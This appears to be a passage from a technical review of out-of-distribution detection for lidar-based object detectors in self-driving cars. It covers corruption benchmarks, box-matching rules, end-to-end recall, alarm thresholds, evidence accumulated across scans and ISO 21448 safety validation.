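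The effect also depends on the kind of fault. *MSC-Bench* (2025) tested six detectors that combine cameras and lidar. Incomplete lidar echoes had little effect on them, but a changed sensor pattern had a large effect. Kong and colleagues found that box detectors cope better than point-labelling networks with small random shifts of the points, but worse with fog, snow and wet ground. A single threshold on a scan score would therefore suit some networks better than others.

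Robo3D is the broadest of these benchmarks for lidar-only detectors. Kong and colleagues applied eight corruptions at three severities to the validation scans of several datasets and reported each detector's errors relative to CenterPoint's. If CenterPoint's accuracy averages 60% in fog and another detector's averages 50%, the second detector has a corruption error of 50/40, or 125%. On KITTI, PointPillars' corruption error averaged 110.7%, with 124.9% in snow and 95.3% with missing beams. These figures rank detectors but don't measure how much accuracy each one lost, because a detector that is less accurate even on clean scans can also score above 100%.

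Some of the simulations are crude. Robo3D simulates dirt on the sensor window by deleting randomly chosen beams through the full rotation, but a patch of mud on the fixed window of a spinning lidar would block a sector. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) describes the fog in nuScenes-C as removing distant points and weakening the rest, without adding false points nearby. An alarm that looks for a ring of nearby returns would therefore catch the fog in Robo3D but miss the fog in nuScenes-C.

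Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect on detection more directly. They ran seven detectors on a clean scan and on a corrupted copy, merged the seven sets of boxes for each, and matched the two results. Their score adds the average change in confidence, the average loss of overlap between matched boxes, and half the share of boxes without a match. For example, suppose the clean scan has ten boxes of one class, the corrupted copy has eight, and seven pairs match. If the matched boxes have an average confidence change of 0.1 and an average overlap of 0.8, the score is 0.1 + (1 − 0.8) + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45.

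A vehicle can't compute this score on the road because it has no clean copy of a rainy scan. The score also counts any change as harm, even if the boxes on the clean scan were wrong. Han and colleagues used the score to order training scans from easy to hard. Together with smaller networks, this ordering raised average precision on corrupted scans by a mean of 4.03 points.

The same pairs of scans could be used to test alarms. Robo3D keeps the labelled boxes when it corrupts a scan, so a team can compute a scan score, count the detector's misses on the same data, and measure how often a high score comes with no additional misses. The alarms then need to be tested on scans from real weather. A team could start with the 1,878 rainy and 1,055 snowy scans that Yan and colleagues recorded, but would have to add boxes because the existing labels are for points.

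## Testing the system and setting the alarm threshold

AUROC and the missed-unknown rate describe only the objects that received a box. Before fitting an alarm to a vehicle, a team also needs to know what share of all unknown objects it catches and how many false alarms it raises. For a method that scores boxes, the test runs in this order:

1. Fix the detector's score cut-off, the confidence below which the program discards a box.
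2. Match the remaining boxes to labelled objects by a fixed rule.
3. Report the hit rate for known and unknown objects separately.
4. Compute the OOD measures on the matched boxes.
5. Choose the alarm threshold on separate recordings.
6. Apply it unchanged to the test recordings, then report the false alarms and the end-to-end recall, which is the share of all labelled unknown objects that the system flags.

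### Matching boxes to objects

Soum-Fontez and colleagues match boxes to labelled objects one at a time, in order of the detector's confidence. They pair each box with the nearest object that is still unmatched, provided the two centres lie within a set distance. They ignore any box with no such object in range.

The distance limit matters most in crowded places. Suppose a pedestrian pushes a stroller whose centre is one metre in front of him, and the detector draws a pedestrian box and a bicycle box, both on the pedestrian. With a limit of 2 metres, the program matches the first box to the pedestrian and the second to the stroller. The stroller then counts as detected although the detector drew no box on it, and an OOD method that rates the second box as familiar is marked wrong. With a limit of 0.5 metres, the program ignores the second box and correctly counts the stroller as missed.

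A strict limit on centre distance can exclude useful boxes for long objects. If only the rear of an 18-metre articulated bus returns points, a useful box may have its centre several metres from the true centre. A limit that grows with the object's size would probably work better than either fixed distance.

The order of the boxes also affects the AUROC. It was 2 points higher when Soum-Fontez and colleagues sorted boxes by the detector's confidence than when they sorted them by the OOD score.

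In STU's object scores, a prediction matches a labeled object if the two overlap by at least 50%. The recall measure that Nekrasov and colleagues use ignores false positives.

### From hit rate to end-to-end recall

Soum-Fontez and colleagues follow the usual box-level convention of treating known objects as positives. Their printed algorithm twice lists an unknown object accepted as known, first as a true positive and then as a false positive. The first entry must refer to a known object.

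An unknown object raises an alarm only if the detector boxes it and the OOD method then flags the box, so

end-to-end recall = hit rate × (1 − missed-unknown rate).

The next table applies this to the Argoverse 2 results of Soum-Fontez and colleagues. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Score cut-off | Matching distance | Hit rate, unknowns | AUROC | Missed-unknown rate | End-to-end recall |
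|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 m | 7.6% | 93.6% | 32.6% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 m | 11.7% | 91.4% | 38.7% | 7.2% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 m | 26.2% | 88.6% | 51.1% | 12.8% |
| 0.03 | 2.0 m | 38.9% | 84.9% | 62.8% | 14.5% |

In the first row, 7.6% × 67.4% gives 5.1%, or about 1,450 of the 28,271 labelled unknowns. In the last row, 38.9% × 37.2% gives 14.5%, or about 4,090. The setting with the best AUROC therefore catches about a third as many unknown objects as the setting with the worst. Throughout this table, recall rises as AUROC falls.

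A high cut-off leaves only the boxes the detector is most confident about, which are apparently easier to sort into known and unknown. Lowering the cut-off adds faint and distant objects. These reduce the AUROC, but the system catches some that a high cut-off would have excluded. Part of the difference between the first and last rows comes from the looser matching, which may include false matches like the stroller. But with the matching distance held at 2 metres, lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.03 doubles the recall.

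A cut-off of 0.03 may still be the wrong choice for a vehicle, because such a low cut-off also lets through many boxes on bushes, walls and bins. The evaluation ignores these boxes when they match no label, but on the road, flagging one is a false alarm. A test should count such boxes separately.

All four rows are also favourable to the method, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples of the same eleven unknown classes and each threshold was set using the test data. Recall is probably lower for objects outside those classes.

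The hit rate also depends on the dataset. The earlier figures for unknown objects, 24.1% on Argoverse 2 and 12.9% on nuScenes, come from a cut-off of 0.3 and a distance of 2 metres. The paper also gives 26.2% for Argoverse 2 at this setting, without explaining the difference. The detector boxed only 50.2% of the known objects on Argoverse 2 and 45.0% on nuScenes, so it probably missed some of the unknown objects because they were far away or hidden.

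### How many alarms would be correct

HD-OOD3D's average precision on Argoverse 2 is 20.0% when measured only on scans containing an unknown object, and 12.6% when measured on all scans. The second figure is the better guide to false alarms, because a vehicle on the road also records scans with no unknown objects.

Neither figure gives the precision (the share of alarms that are correct) at a particular threshold. The published counts allow a rough estimate of it for a threshold that accepts 95% of known objects. The nuScenes column uses the rescaling method of Kösel and colleagues, which missed 36.96% of the unknown objects, and the Argoverse 2 column uses HD-OOD3D, which missed 51.1%.

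| Quantity | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled unknown objects | 4,513 | 28,271 |
| With a matching box | 582 | 6,813 |
| Flagged (correct alarms) | 367 | 3,332 |
| Labelled known objects | 204,528 | 1,391,546 |
| With a matching box | 92,038 | 698,556 |
| Flagged (false alarms) | 4,602 | 34,928 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| End-to-end recall | 8.1% | 11.8% |

The estimate makes these assumptions:

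- The hit rates that Soum-Fontez and colleagues measured on nuScenes also hold for the detector of Kösel and colleagues, who gave no hit rate and matched boxes within 0.5 metres.
- The missed-unknown rate for HD-OOD3D, which comes from scans containing unknowns, holds over all scans.
- The threshold flags exactly 5% of the known objects that have a box.
- Boxes that match no label raise no alarms.

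The estimate depends most on the first assumption. If the detector boxed known and unknown objects equally often, precision on nuScenes would be 21.8% instead of 7.4%. The object counts contain an error, but it has less effect. The known classes that Kösel and colleagues list add up to 187,528, exactly 17,000 fewer than their printed total. Using the smaller number raises the estimate only to 8.0%.

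The 7.4% precision in the table can be checked against the published average precisions. If a method beats chance at every threshold, its average precision is at least the share of positives in the data. The normalizing flow, the weakest method on nuScenes, had an average precision of 2.98% with unknowns as positives and 99.25% with knowns as positives. Unknowns should therefore make up between 0.75% and 2.98% of the scored boxes. That implies a precision between about 9% and 28%, so most of the alarms would still be false. The 7.4% is slightly below this range, so the detector of Kösel and colleagues probably boxed a larger share of the unknowns than the assumed 12.9%.

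### Choosing the threshold on separate data

*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which reviews methods for camera images, points out that measures computed over all thresholds can't be applied directly in a vehicle, because the vehicle needs one threshold. Small changes to that threshold can change the results considerably.

A team can set the threshold so that the system accepts a chosen share of known objects, which requires no labelled unknowns. It can also set the threshold so that the system flags a chosen share of unknown objects, as Yan and colleagues did for DriveOSS. This second method targets recall directly, but the target holds only for objects like those in the validation scenes.

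The scans used to train the detector are a poor basis for setting the alarm threshold, even for known object classes. The detector tends to score the cars and pedestrians in those scans as more familiar than new ones. A threshold that flags 5% of the training objects could therefore flag a much larger share of the cars and pedestrians on a new street.

Accepting 95% of known objects is a convention for comparing methods, but on a vehicle it would flag far too many known objects. In the nuScenes estimate, the detector boxes about 15 known objects per scan, or 1.1 million an hour at 20 scans a second. A team that tolerates one flagged known box an hour would have to accept 99.9999% of them. The validation set has only about 92,000 known boxes, too few to estimate that threshold.

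Many of those boxes are also repeat views of the same objects. Zhang and colleagues allow for this kind of repetition in their STU results by resampling whole sequences when they compute the uncertainty interval for an improvement, so that a long sequence can't dominate it. They report both the number and the percentage of familiar points flagged.

They chose their settings without using any anomalies, so the settings were not tuned to the test. But they made that choice on every fifth scan of two ordinary sequences and trained on the rest. Consecutive scans are a tenth of a second apart, so each scan used for selection has near copies in the training data. It would be safer to use separate sequences for selection and training.

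### Why a fixed threshold drifts

A threshold that flags 5% of known objects in validation can flag a different share on the road, even with the same software, partly because the mix of traffic can differ. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this problem for image classifiers, whose error rates differ between classes.

If a threshold flags 2% of cars and 20% of bicycles, it flags 5% of known objects in a district with five cars for every bicycle and 11% in a district with equal numbers of each, even though the individual cars and bicycles look no different. A separate threshold for each predicted class can hold the rate steady when the mix changes. But it requires enough examples of each class, which is difficult for bicycles in a dataset made up mostly of cars.

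The objects themselves can also change, for example when snow covers parked cars. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) simulates such a change with normally distributed scores that are higher for known items. The scores of known and unknown items both have a standard deviation of 4. The unknown items have a mean of −5, and the mean of the known items drops from 5.5 to 5. At a threshold that accepts 5% of the unknown items, these numbers imply that the share of known items flagged as unknown rises from 16.4% to 19.6%. The share of unknown items accepted stays at 5%, so a team that monitored only that rate would not notice the extra false alarms.

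The paper adapts the threshold using human feedback. For a fleet, this means people have to review some of the boxes the system accepted as well as those it flagged, because the flagged boxes contain no information about the unknown objects it missed.

A simpler check is to track the share of boxes flagged each day. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) presents a more formal test that monitors a stream of camera images and limits the long-run rate of false alerts. With the limit set at 1%, the observed rate was 0.67%. In another experiment, the test detected a changed camera angle in all 100 trials, after an average of 21.8 time steps.

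Neither check identifies the cause. The share of flagged boxes rises both when a lidar slips in its mount and when the vehicle enters a district full of shopping trolleys. Raising the threshold would be suitable for a slipped lidar until someone repairs the mount, but it would suppress correct alarms about the trolleys.

### Combining evidence from successive scans

A vehicle's lidar scans most obstacles many times, so a simple rule is to raise an alarm only after an object has been flagged in several scans. *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval* (2022) tracks unknown regions through camera video and keeps only those that last for several frames, which reduces false positives.

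Jiang and colleagues instead average each lidar point's score with those of matching points in up to four earlier scans, giving more weight to closer and more recent matches. They use the vehicle's motion to align the earlier scans with the current one. A point without a match keeps its current score.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) is more flexible than counting. It adds up the evidence for an unknown object and never falls below zero:

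S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ℓ_t).

Here ℓ_t is the logarithm of the ratio of the latest result's probability for an unknown object to its probability for a known one. Suppose a method flags 63% of unknown objects and 5% of known ones in each scan. A flag then adds ln(0.63/0.05) = 2.53, and a scan without a flag adds ln(0.37/0.95) = −0.94. If the results for an object are flag, flag, no flag, flag, the running sum is 2.53, 5.07, 4.12, 6.66. With an alarm level of 6, the alarm goes off at the fourth scan.

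*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies CUSUM to errors in predicting how other road users will move. The worst-case average detection delay was 3 samples for the version with the most knowledge of the error distribution and 8 for the version with the least. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that adapting the alarm threshold to the current pattern of errors gave shorter delays than a single threshold, without increasing false alarms. Its method resets the sum to zero after an alarm so that it can detect the next event.

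*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) accumulates evidence in a similar way from simulated camera images. It reports very few false alarms and a delay of less than 20 frames, or one second.

None of these three studies scored lidar objects, where repeated errors are a serious problem. If a method wrongly flags 5% of known objects and its errors are independent from scan to scan, three false flags in a row occur once in 8,000 cases. But the mail truck that Kösel and colleagues' method flagged probably looks odd in every scan. If the errors depend entirely on the object, three false flags in a row still occur once in 20 cases. Accumulating results over several scans therefore removes errors that vary between scans but not those that repeat. A team can find out which kind it has by measuring false alarms per physical object instead of per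 scan.

Waiting for more scans also leaves less distance for braking. At ten scans a second, waiting from the first scan to the fourth delays the alarm by 0.3 seconds. This lowers the highest speed from which a vehicle can stop within 20 metres from 38 to 34 km/h (with a one-second reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², as before). An alarm that arrives too late for the vehicle to stop in time shouldn't count towards recall.

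### What the vehicle does on an alarm

The mildest response is to keep the obstacle but drop its label. The vehicle still avoids the stroller but stops predicting that it will move like a bicycle. *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a tracker that works this way. It predicts that unclassified objects will keep their current speed and direction, and uses more elaborate motion models only for vehicles.

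That assumption is reasonable for a mattress but risky for a dog, which can change direction suddenly, so the planner should also leave more room. The box may also be wrong, because the detector fitted it to a known class. The extent of the lidar points is a safer guide to the object's size.

Slowing down gives the vehicle more time to observe an object. Under the braking assumptions above, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the stopping distance from 30 metres to 14. The vehicle can start to slow gently on weak evidence and brake hard only when the system has repeatedly flagged an object in its path.

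Handing over to a human is too slow for most single obstacles. A vehicle at 100 km/h travels 139 metres in the five seconds a driver may need to take control. A handover makes more sense when a whole-scan alarm shows that fog is building up, or when the vehicle has stopped and a remote operator can look at the object.

Recording the scans around each alarm gives engineers new examples to label. These recordings will not contain objects that the system missed without raising an alarm, so the engineers also need randomly chosen scans and scans from moments when a safety driver braked but the system did not.

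False braking is itself dangerous because it can cause a rear-end collision or make occupants fall. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the safety standard ISO 21448 in which unintended automatic emergency braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers.

To show this with a test drive that allows no false braking at all, the required distance is

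distance = −ln(α)/A,

where A is the acceptable rate per kilometre and α is the accepted risk of passing a system that is worse than A. If A is one per million kilometres (an invented figure) and α is 5%, the test takes 3.0 million kilometres. A single false braking fails it, and the team can't simply drive on to dilute the failure, because that would raise the risk of passing a bad system.

Most false braking causes no crash, so the acceptable rate of false braking can be higher than the acceptable rate of harm. Suppose another vehicle is following closely in 20% of cases, its driver fails to react in 10% of those, and half of the resulting collisions are serious enough to count as harm. One false braking in 100 then causes harm. The acceptable rate of false braking becomes one per 10,000 kilometres, and the required test distance falls to 30,000 kilometres.

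The threshold used in benchmarks is far from this. In the nuScenes estimate, it flags about 0.76 known objects per scan. At 36 km/h and 20 scans a second, that would be about 1,500 flags per kilometre. Many would be repeat flags of the same objects, and most of those objects would be outside the vehicle's path, but the rate is still too high for the raw alarm to control the brakes.

### What the results support under ISO 21448

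ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its specification or performance is not good enough, such as when a working detector fails to detect a mattress. Faults such as a broken laser fall under another standard, ISO 26262. ISO has listed ISO 21448 as due for revision since October 2025.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains the standard's vocabulary. The detector's inability to recognise the mattress is a functional insufficiency, and the mattress on the road is the triggering condition that turns it into dangerous behaviour. The standard aims to reduce unknown hazardous situations until the remaining risk is acceptable. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system, explains that testing does this by uncovering hazardous situations, which the team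 can then test deliberately.

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021) argues that this process should lead to a requirement for a supervisor that monitors the network for unfamiliar input. An OOD method can serve as that supervisor. Benchmark results can then support a limited claim, for example that a particular system flags a stated share of strollers within 30 metres in dry weather.

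Staged tests can also help estimate a failure rate. Betschinske and colleagues describe splitting this rate into how often the triggering condition occurs and how often the system then fails. If a fleet meets an unlisted obstacle in its lane once every 10,000 kilometres and the system misses 20% of them, it misses one per 50,000 kilometres. The encounter rate comes from the fleet's recordings and the miss rate from staged tests. If the team establishes each rate with 97.5% confidence, it has at least 95% confidence in their product. The miss rate will be wrong unless the staged obstacles resemble those on the road.

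Multiplying the miss rates of a box detector and a point-scoring network would be a mistake because both use the same scan, so both miss a pallet that returns no points. Betschinske and colleagues point out that, in general, redundancy reduces the amount of testing only if the team has ruled out shared failures or included them in the statistics.

No finite test set can bound the miss rate for all unknown objects, because a system could flag every object in the set and miss all others. Even a perfect score therefore proves nothing about other objects without an assumption about how the test objects were chosen.

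Test objects are usually assumed to be independent random draws from the objects the vehicle will meet. If a system misses none of 600 such objects, its miss rate on that population is below 0.5% with 95% confidence (3.0/600). Staged objects are not random draws, because researchers picked them. Repeated scans of the same ladder are not independent, so the 600 must count physical objects rather than scans.

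Real driving comes closer to random sampling, so a team can use it to estimate how much is missing from its list. A standard estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of obstacles seen to get the chance that the next obstacle will be of a new kind. If a fleet has recorded 1,000 obstacles and 60 kinds appeared only once, about 6% of future obstacles will be of new kinds. A system that handles every recorded kind perfectly could still miss all of these.

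The estimate holds only while the roads, seasons and cargo stay the same. It also averages over common and rare objects, so a system could miss every wheelchair and still have a low average miss rate. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that no known shortcut fully replaces field testing, and the standard requires monitoring after release. Yan and colleagues say that results on DriveOSS do not show that a system is ready for the road.

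### What a test report must state

- The detector, its score cut-off and the full matching rule, including the treatment of boxes that match nothing.
- Which class counts as positive in each measure.
- The hit rates for known and unknown objects, by class and distance.
- Any unknown objects used in training or in choosing settings.
- The alarm threshold and the recordings used to choose it.
- End-to-end recall at that threshold, counting only alarms that leave room to stop.
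- False alarms per hour or kilometre, including those in scans without unknown objects.
- The number of physical objects and separate sequences in the test, with an uncertainty range based on whole sequences.
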